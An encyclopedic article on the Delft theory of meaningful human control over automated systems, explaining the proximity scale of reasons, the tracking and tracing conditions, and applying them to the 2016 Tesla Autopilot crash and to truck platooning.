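# The proximity scale of reasons in the theory of meaningful human control

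## Meaningful human control and the question of whose reasons count

Meaningful human control is a standard for automated machines such as weapons and self-driving cars. A machine meets it when its behaviour responds to human reasons and some human remains responsible for what it does, even if nobody is operating it at the time. One philosophical theory of this standard grew out of an argument about weapons, and researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have developed it in a series of papers since 2018. The proximity scale of reasons is a tool for applying that theory. It orders the human reasons that a car might respond to, from a driver's intention to brake to the values of a society.

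### From weapons to responsibility gaps

In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that the operation of its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, thought this promise was too weak. The group pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that nobody imagines a weapon that operates without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so "human control" in that sense rules out very little. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, meaning that the people behind an attack have adequate information about the target, the setting and the weapon's effects, that a human operator starts the attack by a positive action, and that those people answer for the outcome.

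UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credited the group with coining the term in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). It found the term intuitively appealing, although nobody had defined it precisely. Some readers took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others thought good design and predictable functioning were sufficient, even without an operator involved in each attack.

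The phrase "meaningful human control" is still used and contested. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross responded by repeating its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control, as the legal news service JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts' draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch accepted either wording in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), provided the text prohibits systems that inherently lack such control.

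People who call for meaningful human control are partly worried about blame. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. To blame someone fairly, we have to suppose that they could foresee and control what happened, and with a machine that learns, perhaps nobody could. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, or that they are new. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, take them seriously and adopt a classification of four kinds. There may be nobody to blame, nobody involved who can explain what the machine did, no public official who can account for it, or nobody able to meet their obligation to prevent the harm.

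A responsibility gap can arise without exotic technology. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. If something goes wrong, neither group can fairly be blamed, because neither had both the knowledge and the responsibility.

### Guidance control

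That example comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), who set out to supply the missing definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They looked for it in compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. This view is attractive because, if responsibility does not rest on a special power found only in human minds, handing a decision to a machine does not automatically end it.

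Their model is a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It holds that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. Whether she has this control depends on the process, or "mechanism", that led her to act. The mechanism has to be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of circumstances, a person acting on it would recognise a strong reason to do otherwise and act on that reason. A man with agoraphobia might see someone on the street who needs help and agree that he ought to go out, but be unable to do so. The mechanism he is acting on fails this test.

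The mechanism must also be the agent's own. She must understand that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to her because of them, and she must base these beliefs on proper evidence. A brainwashed person does not own the mechanism, because the reasons her behaviour responds to may not be hers. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, however, knows what kind of procedure she has chosen and cannot shift responsibility for the outcome to the coin.

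Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, in the spirit of some philosophers who hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition on people and machine together, which they call tracking, and ownership into a condition they call tracing. They present both as necessary for meaningful human control. They treat guidance control as a promising place to start and do not defend it as the correct theory of responsibility.

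### Tracking

A system satisfies tracking when it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between the human and the result. "Reason" here covers intentions, plans, goals, norms and values, though critics dispute this broad usage.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the facts, meaning that you would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. A system can give the right answers while tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Whether a system passes the tracking test therefore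 depends on what it would do if the facts were different, and if the people behind it had different reasons. It doesn't have to be perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on the purpose.

The driving cases in this literature mostly concern dual-mode vehicles, which a person can either drive by hand or leave to an automated system. Engineers classify driving automation using levels 0 to 5, defined by SAE International, a standards body. Up to level 2, the human is still the driver and must supervise constantly, while the car helps with steering and speed. From level 3 upwards, the automation drives, though at level 3 the human must take over when the system signals. Level 5 is full automation.

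Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that a dual-mode car does well on tracking if we consider only what the driver wants at that moment. When she wants to go right and turns the wheel, the car goes right. It slows when she brakes, and the automation gives way when she touches the controls.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of failure is the 2016 crash of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a level 2 system. The car's sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the collision killed the car's driver. Tesla's defence was that he had not been monitoring the car, despite several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio grant that the car would have stopped if he had braked in time, but they think this is the standard for an old-fashioned car. The driver wanted to leave the driving to the machine, as his long absence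 from the controls showed, and he also wanted to arrive alive. The Tesla could not satisfy both wishes. Before it missed the lorry, it had also failed to detect that he was in no state to step in, when it should have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. This counts as a failure only if his wish to arrive safely is a reason the car should respond to, because he never acted on an intention to brake that the car could have failed to follow.

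### Tracing

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver is a familiar example. She is incapable of driving responsibly at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility goes back to her choice, while sober, to drink knowing that she would drive.

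For an automated car, the relevant people may be different, and the relevant moment may be years before the crash. With assisted cruise control, tracing would hold if the driver had trained to use the system, knew which tasks remained hers, accepted that she would answer for them, and was able to do them in practice. It fails when the manufacturer knows the limits of the car or the average driver and uses the terms and conditions to shift responsibility to the customer, who accepts it while overestimating the car or her own ability to retake control. The manufacturer is then in the same position as the programmers in the weapons case.

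Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suspect that something like it happened in the Tesla crash, where the driver may have lacked training for this kind of supervision and may have been misled by the name "Autopilot". This is conjecture about one driver, but the general complaint has some support from practice. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that eleven Dutch driving examiners told the Delft researchers in a focus group that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

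Tracing is therefore meant to help prevent harm as well as to find a culprit afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want there to be people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

### Control beyond the car

The whole sociotechnical system has to track the relevant reasons. For driving, this system includes the vehicle, its users, designers and regulators, the road, and the traffic rules. The definition is deliberately broad, and an example in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven shows why this is useful. If an automated car cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists, engineers could improve the car, or a city could give automated cars their own lanes, where they never meet a cyclist. With separate lanes, the car might remain under meaningful human control without any change to its software.

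Roads and rules belong in the system for another reason. A traffic light reflects the intentions of the people who designed the junction and of the authority that made the rules, so a car that stops at red is responding to those intentions. The car does not have to understand them, because humans elsewhere in the system can, or designers can build the right response into the hardware. This wide notion of the system, which includes drivers, roads and laws, makes failures harder to diagnose. A crash may show that the system failed to respond to somebody's reasons, but finding out which part to change takes further work.

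This differs considerably from the usual idea of control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues note that the international conventions on road traffic of 1949 and 1968 treat control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. On the Delft account, directly causing an outcome is not enough for control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes the attack, but he does not control it in the sense that matters for responsibility.

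Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that a person can be in control from far away and long before an attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist that a human must decide on each attack near the time it happens. Mark Roorda has replied that commanders can keep sufficient control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, but they doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough for existing procedures to be sufficient.

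Applied to traffic, the principle means that a legislator who has never touched the car can be one of its controllers, if the car responds to the law she helped make. It also means that more automation can bring more human control. A Tesla that could recognise an unresponsive driver and pull over would have been more automated than the one that crashed, and on this account it would have responded better to what its driver wanted.

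### Which reasons, and whose

Once legislators, manufacturers and drivers can all be controllers, somebody has to decide whose reasons a car should respond to. The definition of tracking is of little help, because its only explicit restriction is that the agents be human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system can meet the definition without responding to its operator if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers.

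In their own examples, the same weapon could pass or fail the tracking condition, depending on whether we count a commander's reasons or the law's. They hold that current robotic weapons are likely to fail tracking because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. They also describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with those laws and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In that case they consider tracking satisfied, since the weapon does what she wants. They accept this result. In their view, meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct, and which agents and reasons matter has to be decided case by case.

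As a first sketch, they suggest that an automated car should always comply with the official traffic rules, sometimes with the unwritten conventions of the road, and possibly not with an individual driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of either. They add that two people who agree on the tracking condition could still disagree about whether a given car meets it, because they hold different views about the norms.

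An engineer cannot build a system to this definition, because it does not sort the human reasons that might be relevant. For example, a driver who is late wants to go faster, the law sets a limit, and the people who live along the road would like everyone to go slower still. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought designers needed a way to identify and classify reasons, so that they could work out which ones a system can respond to at all. They also needed an account of how the reasons relate to one another and to the system's behaviour. Without these, designers would have only a vague idea of "relevance" to guide them, and their choices could easily be arbitrary.

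The two philosophers wanted an objective framework for debating which reasons should prevail, and they proposed basing it on how closely each reason bears on what the system does. They did not expect the framework to settle the debate, because they thought reasonable people would continue to disagree.

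## The original scale, from a turn of the wheel to the values of a society

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio based the proximity scale on older work in two fields. Traffic psychology provided a model of what drivers do, and the philosophy of action provided an account of how a person's reasons relate to one another and to her behaviour.

### The three tasks of a driver

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three tasks. Strategic planning covers the whole journey, including the choice of route. Tactical manoeuvring means responding to the surrounding road and traffic, for example by turning at a junction or pulling into a gap, and takes seconds or minutes. Operational control consists of the mostly automatic movements that make up a manoeuvre, such as turning the wheel, and takes seconds or less. The higher tasks coordinate and constrain the lower ones. Once a driver has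 decided to go to the station, only some turnings make sense, and once she has chosen a turning, she has to brake in time for it.

This division helps engineers decide which driving tasks a machine should support. Michon and Kuiken, in *Generic Intelligent Driver Support*, describe a European project to build an electronic "co-driver". The co-driver had a navigation system for planning, collision avoidance for manoeuvring, and aids for controlling speed and heading. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think the model also suits partly automated cars, where the automation can take over the operational and tactical tasks while the driver keeps the strategic one.

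Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object to the standard that, in their paraphrase, a system is under an agent's control to the extent that it responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Since responding to any one of these is enough, a passenger who enters a destination and falls asleep would count as controlling the car, even if she has no idea how it drives. They describe people in this position as holding "very loose reins" and worry that the car's actions could easily differ from what the person would have decided.

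The definition also allows the controller to be a machine. If the car's movements correspond to the operations of its software, the software is in operational control, but nobody can hold software responsible for a crash. A standard that treats human and artificial controllers alike could therefore leave a responsibility gap.

None of this is an objection to Michon's model as psychology. He wanted better models of how drivers think and behave. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio admit it is unclear how far his three levels of performance correspond to control in general.

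Other researchers have criticised the psychology itself. Michon wrote that a full model of driving should explain how control switches from one level to another at the right moment. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, think this implies that control is on only one level at a time. They point out that drivers can stay in their lane, overtake, and monitor the fuel and the expected time of arrival all at once. Their model has four control loops that run simultaneously, so a change in the driver's goals, such as a new arrival time, can affect the lower loops and lead to riskier manoeuvres. The proximity scale needs the same assumption of simultaneity, because it treats several reasons, some close and some remote, as bearing on a single movement of the car.

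### Intentions, plans and norms

The philosophical half of the scale begins with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes three kinds of intention. A person can do something intentionally, such as opening a door. She can act with a further intention, as when she enters a flat to steal. She can also intend something she has not yet begun, such as going to the cinema tonight. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio read these as intentions at different distances from action, because an intention can coincide with an action, accompany it or come before it.

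These kinds of intention depend on one another. We recognise that someone is intentionally opening a door partly because we have the idea that she might be doing it for a further purpose, and we understand further purposes because we know what it is to intend something.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio read Anscombe as also holding that intentions are mainly useful for making sense of what people do, since physical explanations identify causes better. Philosophers of action should therefore classify reasons by their relations to one another and to the behaviour they explain, much as logicians classify forms of argument. The proximity scale is an attempt to do this for automated systems.

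Michael Bratman continued the project in the 1980s with a theory of plans. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to drive to her sister's house on Friday. She does not reconsider the decision every hour, she avoids making other arrangements that conflict with it, and she starts thinking about how to get there. Her sister can make arrangements too. In Bratman's theory, intentions for the future resist revision, push a person's other intentions towards consistency, and help people coordinate with their later selves and with each other.

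Alfred Mele later named the two ends of this range, calling an intention for the present moment "proximal" and an intention for a later time "distal". Mecacci and Santoni de Sio often attribute the distinction to Bratman, but the labels come from Mele's summary of Bratman's work.

Bratman's plans belong to individuals, even when they help people to coordinate. To extend the scale beyond individuals, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn to Joseph Raz, who argued in 1975 that rules and norms can also be reasons for action. They see norms as similar to plans. A plan to drive home organises the smaller intentions that make up the journey, and a traffic rule organises the plans and intentions of everyone on the road. If a plan can have a place on the scale because it structures more proximal intentions, a norm can have a more distal place for the same reason.

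This step is the most ambitious because it extends the scale beyond the mind of a single person. It raises the question of what it means for a group, a company or a state to have an intention. Philosophers have written a great deal about collective intentions, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention this work only in a footnote and set it aside for lack of space.

### The accordion effect

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sum up the philosophical lesson with the phrase "accordion effect". An action can have several correct explanations, narrower or broader depending on how many of the agent's nested reasons they include. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio credit Donald Davidson with the phrase, but Davidson took it from Joel Feinberg, who introduced it in the 1960s.

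Feinberg and Davidson were mainly interested in descriptions of actions and their consequences. In Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room, and alerts a prowler he does not know is there. Davidson treats these as four descriptions of one action, so a description can include an effect the man never intended. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio broaden only the reasons, so that each broader explanation mentions something else the agent wanted. This narrower use suits a theory of tracking, since a car that alerts a prowler by accident is not responding to anyone's reason for alerting him.

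Davidson's view also fits slightly awkwardly with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it, a person's reason for acting is a belief paired with a desire, and the pair both causes the action and makes rational sense of it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present Anscombe as separating these two roles and holding that reasons make sense of actions but do not cause them. Their own definition orders reasons by how closely they "influence" a system's behaviour, which sounds causal, but much of their discussion is about which reasons explain the behaviour. The distinction rarely matters for a driver's own intentions, because the intention that best explains a turn of the wheel is usually also the one that produced it.

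### From a person's reasons to a system's behaviour

Traditional philosophers of action studied the relation between a person's reasons and her own actions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the same structure to a person's reasons and the behaviour of a system of people and machines. On their account, a person's reason can explain what a car does.

To build the scale, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio first match Michon's tasks to the philosophers' intentions. Operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions, such as the intention to brake. Strategic tasks correspond to distal intentions, such as the plan to drive home, and both Michon and Bratman use the word "plans" for them. Tactical manoeuvring has no counterpart of its own among proximal and distal intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't see this as a problem, because they think that both models divide up a continuous space and that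 Michon made finer divisions for his own purposes.

They then extend the range beyond Michon's model, which mostly concerns one driver's reasoning, by adding norms and values. In the published figure, proximal intentions are typically closest in time to the system's behaviour, followed by plans, while norms and values are further away. They give less argument for including values than for including the rest. Their discussion of Raz is about rules and norms, but the figure's caption refers to his "values and norms".

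The figure also links kinds of reasons to the agents who typically hold them. Drivers and other users tend to have reasons close to the system's behaviour. A government's reasons are more distal, and it expresses them in laws and regulations that constrain the plans and intentions of individuals. But a driver can also have very distal reasons, such as career ambitions.

The order of the reasons is the only essential part of the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they don't mean a reason's proximity as an absolute value, and that dividing the scale into classes is convenient but unnecessary. Classes make it easier to compare the scale with the models behind it and to connect reasons with groups of people. Someone studying a different system could use more or fewer classes.

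The connection between reasons and people may be the most useful part of the scale for a designer. Once she knows who holds a reason, she can ask whether that person currently controls the system and, if not, what would have to change. She might find, for example, that a car responds reliably to its driver's steering but hardly at all to the authority that sets the speed limit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio encourage this kind of graded assessment by treating tracking as a criterion that a system can satisfy to a greater or lesser extent, whereas the original theory presented it as a necessary condition.

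### Time and complexity

According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, two things determine how proximal a reason is, and one of them is time. An intention to brake usually comes just before the car slows down, while the plan to drive home may be hours old and the speed limit may be decades old.

The other is complexity. A distal reason is usually more complex than a proximal one and contains simpler reasons as parts. The plan to go home consists of taking certain roads at certain speeds, and taking one of those roads consists of braking, steering right at the crossroads and accelerating again. The breakdown normally stops there, because an intention to steer right contains no simpler intentions. Proximal reasons therefore explain behaviour in fine detail, while distal reasons explain why the system adopted a particular strategy.

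Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that complex reasons explain and affect a system's behaviour only through more proximal ones. For example, a wish to be at home leads to a choice of route, which leads to a decision to take the next exit, which leads to a movement of the wheel.

But people often have the plan without the smaller intentions. Someone who takes a train or a taxi intends to arrive at a certain place at a certain time, but does not form intentions about the speed on each bend, and in a train she could not act on them anyway. In a taxi, the driver has these smaller intentions. In a fully automated car, perhaps nobody does. If so, the passenger's plan can only affect the car through steps that the software carries out, which are not human reasons. The claim that complex reasons work through simpler ones is then true of the car's operations, but there may be no human reasons at the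 lower end of the scale for that journey.

Judging proximity by time takes more care with machines than with people. A person's intention to raise her arm coincides with the movement or comes immediately before it, but a machine may respond much later. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars whose operator on Earth intends to steer it away from a crater. The vehicle responds perfectly, but only after about 14 minutes. If proximity meant the absolute time between a reason and the behaviour, the operator's intention to steer would seem rather distal.

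They avoid this result by comparing reasons with each other. Suppose the operator decided at eight in the morning to survey the area around the crater, and decided at noon to steer left. If the vehicle responded instantly, the plan would come four hours before the turn, and the intention to steer would coincide with the turn. The delay adds 14 minutes to both intervals, so the plan comes four hours and 14 minutes before the turn and the intention comes 14 minutes before it, but their order is unchanged. This works whenever the delay is the same for every reason being compared.

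The scale does not show whether the response arrives in time. A vehicle two minutes from the edge of the crater would fall in, even though the operator's intention is as proximal as a reason can be. The remedy would be to let the vehicle respond on its own to the more general aim of staying out of craters.

Ranking reasons by time or by complexity usually gives the same order in examples like these, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not explain how to combine the two when the orders differ. Veluwenkamp finds the scale very useful but observes that they never define it exactly.

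### Four reasons to steer right

The steering example in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's paper applies the scale to a single event. A car on a motorway steers right. We can explain this by the driver's intention to leave the motorway, her intention to go home, or her plan to go to bed early so that she is rested the next day, which is part of her goal of doing well in her profession. All of these are good reasons for wanting the car to steer right, and the list could continue. The intention to steer right is at the proximal end of the scale.

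While everything goes smoothly, an observer cannot tell which of these reasons the car is responding to, since they are all reasons for the same movement. The differences appear when circumstances change. If roadworks had closed the exit, a car that responded only to the intention to steer right would drive into the barriers, while one that responded to the intention to go home would continue to the next exit. If the detour were very long, a car that responded to the plan for an early night might suggest a hotel.

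Each step up the scale therefore gives the system more ways of serving the driver, because a distal reason leaves open how to satisfy it, but it also requires the system to know more about her. Torque on the steering wheel is good evidence that she wants to turn. A destination in the navigation system is fairly good evidence that she wants to go home. Her professional ambitions are much harder to detect, and she might not want her car to consider them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio agree that designing a car to respond to plans is far more complicated than designing one to respond to proximal intentions. They note that existing cars can respond to plans to some extent, since they can drive long distances on their own, but less reliably than to the wheel and the pedals.

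### The 2016 crash

On this scale, the Tesla that crashed in 2016 responded to its driver's proximal intentions but not to his more distal plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the result a "control gap". Once the driver let go of the controls, he was no longer carrying out the plan himself, and Tesla had not designed the car to do so reliably. They use the crash to discuss dual-mode cars in general and do not try to settle who was to blame.

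*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) is the official account of the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the report, a lorry turned left across the Tesla's path on a four-lane road near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The Tesla was travelling at 74 miles per hour on Autopilot, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The car struck the side of the trailer and passed underneath, and the impact tore off its roof.

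Much of this account supports Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, including their point that the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. The NTSB found that the brakes worked and that the driver could have seen the lorry early enough to act, with about ten seconds to respond.

They are also right that the car did not recognise the lorry. Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic, which was normal at the time. None of the manufacturers that the US road safety regulator (NHTSA) contacted said that their automatic emergency brakes were designed for such collisions. NHTSA's investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), covered 43,781 Tesla cars, and the NTSB reports that it found no defect in the design of the crash avoidance systems. A car can therefore work as its makers intended and still fail to track its driver's reasons, because tracking depends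 on what people want from the system as well as on what the manufacturer built it to do.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are less accurate about how the car dealt with an inattentive driver. They write that he did not react to its repeated requests to remain alert, and that the car had no alternative strategy, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. The car did have one. When the system had not detected the driver's hands for some time, it displayed a message telling him to hold the wheel. If he ignored the message, the system sounded a chime, then a louder one, and then displayed a final warning. If he ignored that too, Autopilot would turn on the hazard lights and bring the car to a full stop in its own lane, which is more dangerous than pulling over.

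The driver never let the sequence reach the second chime. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of his 41-minute journey. In that time the car displayed the first message seven times and went on to the first chime six times. Each touch on the wheel restarted the sequence, and the system detected his hands for only 25 seconds in total while Autopilot was on. He did react to the warnings, but only by doing the minimum that kept Autopilot running. His last input, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 miles per hour. The car covered a little over two miles at that speed before it hit the lorry.

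These facts correct Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's description but arguably strengthen their diagnosis. The car had a safeguard that served the driver's plan to arrive alive, and he could postpone it indefinitely by touching the wheel. That touch, a very proximal input, repeatedly overrode a safeguard that served a more distal reason.

The safeguard also relied on the wrong evidence of attention. It measured torque on the steering wheel, which the NTSB judged a poor substitute because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Like the image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves, the car responded consistently to something that often accompanies what it was meant to detect. It would have responded the same way to a driver who was touching the wheel but paying no attention.

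A shorter interval between warnings would have helped only in part, because the Tesla driver might have touched the wheel without looking up. The NTSB mentions a new United Nations regulation for Europe under which lane-keeping systems must warn a driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch off in a controlled way after a minute. Under that rule, the driver would have had to touch the wheel again or lose the lane-keeping before he reached the lorry.

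### Other people's reasons in the same crash

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio focus on the driver's reasons when they analyze the crash. The scale also covers other people's reasons, and the details of the accident allow a wider analysis.

The speed limit on the road was 65 miles per hour. The car drove at the 74 the driver requested, and the software would have allowed up to 90. Earlier in the journey, on a road without a central divider, it had limited him to 5 miles per hour above the limit. So the traffic law constrained the car's speed fairly closely on the earlier road and very little on the later one, because Tesla had classified the two roads differently.

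Tesla also had good reasons to keep Autopilot off roads like this one. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, and elsewhere it specified roads that drivers enter and leave by ramps. The crash happened at a junction on a road without such restricted access. Tesla left the driver to follow the manual, and he could still switch Autopilot on there.

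The analysis should also include the lorry driver. He had a duty to give way, and the NTSB listed his failure to do so as part of the probable cause, together with the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for so long. If the system includes everyone on the road, as the Delft theory holds, the lorry driver's failure to respond to a norm was also part of the system's failure, and it came shortly before the car failed to respond to a plan.

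### More automation and more control

A car needs better automation to respond to a driver's plans as reliably as it responds to her hands. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore conclude that more automation can mean more human control, provided the automation makes the system more responsive to the relevant human reasons.

The investigators' recommendations partly fit this conclusion. The NTSB asked manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. It also expected that more advanced systems would move a car out of traffic before stopping it for an incapacitated driver, which is very close to the emergency-lane manoeuvre that the two philosophers wanted. Both measures add automation to serve something the driver wants.

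However, the NTSB also asked manufacturers to prevent drivers from using automated systems in conditions for which they were not designed. Tesla made a similar change in September 2016. After three warnings, its updated software switched off the automatic steering and kept it off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. In these cases, control improves because the car does less of the driving. The software still has to enforce the restriction, so this is not simply a return to manual control. But it shows that the condition in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's conclusion matters more than the amount of automation, since a car that drives itself less can respond better to human reasons.

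A car that responds to distal reasons will sometimes have to act against proximal ones, as the Tesla would have done if it had stopped despite the driver's touch on the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want designers to decide in advance how a system should handle such conflicts. They sketch a two-rule algorithm and illustrate it with stories about two drivers on a foggy night.

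## The engineering versions, in which proximity is a place in the traffic system

A designer who must decide in advance how a car will handle conflicting reasons needs to know where each reason can affect the car's behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale orders the reasons but contains no parts that an engineer could change. Simeon Calvert, who studies road traffic at Delft, has tried to supply such parts. In the versions he and various colleagues have published since 2018, "proximal" increasingly means close to the operation of the vehicle, and "distal" means acting on it from further away, as a manufacturer or a ministry does.

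The engineering and philosophical papers share some authors. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio co-wrote the earliest of the engineering papers, and Calvert co-wrote the overview that Santoni de Sio and colleagues published in 2022. The meaning of proximity changed gradually, without open disagreement.

### A line of lorries

In truck platooning, lorries drive in a close line and the leading lorry sends its speed and acceleration to the others by radio. The followers copy it almost at once, so they can drive as little as 0.3 seconds apart, which reduces air resistance and saves fuel. At that distance a driver sees little except the back of the lorry ahead and has no time to react to an emergency himself.

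Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, tried to work out who controls a truck platoon. They wrote before Mecacci and Santoni de Sio finished their paper on the scale, and they used only two classes of reasons, drivers' proximal intentions and distal plans.

They apply the distinction to an invented case. John is leading a platoon from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the signposted exit, so he decides to take the next one and tells nobody. Some of the drivers behind him notice, take the wheel and leave at the signposted exit. The others follow John and get stuck in a provincial town. Mr Bos, who runs the company, fires everyone who arrived late, reasoning that each of them had a steering wheel.

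Calvert and colleagues think Mr Bos is using the wrong notion of control. The platoon responded to both John's intentions and his plan. Each following lorry responded to its own driver's hands but not to his plan to reach Rotterdam, because its designers had built it to follow the leader. The drivers who missed the exit were therefore not in meaningful control, and perhaps not fully responsible. More surprisingly, neither were the drivers who caught it. Their lorries were no different, and if they had been a moment slower they would have ended up in the same town. On this theory, tracking depends on what a system would do in other circumstances as well as on what it did.

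As a remedy, they suggest giving each lorry information about where its own driver is going. The lorry would follow the leader only while the leader's reasons were compatible with its driver's, and would otherwise leave the platoon automatically. They generalise this into a design rule that each part of a system should respond to as many of the relevant reasons as are available, and that designers should make as many available as possible. The rule is easy to follow when the reasons agree, but when they conflict, the remedy favours the person in the cab over the person at the front. Proximity cannot explain why, since both of them have a plan about the route.

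The examples in the 2018 classification are all drivers' reasons. It has no category for the reasons of the designers who made the lorries follow the leader, or for those of Mr Bos, who presumably wanted the cargo to reach Rotterdam more than anyone else did.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) filled part of this gap in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* by adopting the whole scale, from intentions to values. They count designers, road authorities, a haulage company's planners and society at large as distal agents. They call these agents "external" to the system, in quotation marks because the Delft theory treats them as part of it. They say little about these agents because distal influence depends so heavily on context.

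They say much more about operating limits. Engineers call these the "operational design domain", meaning the conditions they designed a system to work in, such as certain types of road, clear lane markings or an attentive driver. A vehicle may fail to detect that it has left these conditions, or it may drift in and out of them, for example where roadworks have erased a short stretch of markings.

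In one of their hypothetical cases, three lorries approach roadworks that close their lane. The leading driver expects the automation to change lanes, loses confidence in it and swerves. The second lorry's automation cannot copy such a sharp swerve within its operating limits, so it hands control to the driver with 1.5 seconds and about 30 metres to go. He crashes into the roadworks, and the third lorry crashes after him. The drivers who crashed could hardly have done better, given that professional lorry drivers in a simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues needed two to three seconds on average to take over, even when they had been monitoring the system.

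Calvert and colleagues conclude that tracing failed because the leading driver misunderstood the automation, the other drivers could not act in time, and the designers had not built the system for this situation. That seems right. But they also judge that tracking was largely satisfied. They note that the manoeuvre lay outside the operating limits, and add only that the following drivers had no say in whether to trust the automation.

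This second verdict is hard to accept, because the drivers surely planned to arrive safely and two of them crashed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio counted the similar Tesla crash of 2016 as a failure of tracking, even though Tesla had not designed the car to detect crossing traffic either. The operating limits have become part of the standard for deciding whether a vehicle follows human reasons, so a vehicle can meet the standard by doing what its makers built it to do, whatever the people inside wanted.

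### Layers for people, vehicles and roads

The next version of the scale includes the vehicle and the road. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) calls it the Integrated System Proximity framework. It extends *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), which divided automated driving into its core components, mainly those of the vehicle and the driver.

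Part of the argument for the extension comes from other kinds of transport. By 2018, 42 cities had fully automated metros, and Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident caused mainly by a failure of the automation. They credit separate tracks, doors between platform and train, and staffed control rooms, none of which is part of the train's software. In contrast, the pilots in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, did not know that Boeing had installed the automatic system they were fighting. An analysis of only the person at the controls would miss most of the reasons for the metros' safety and much of what led to the crashes.

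The framework is a diagram with three layers, for humans, vehicles and infrastructure. Each layer runs from distal to proximal and has two rows, one for reasons and one for "system control components", Calvert and colleagues' term for whatever acts on those reasons.

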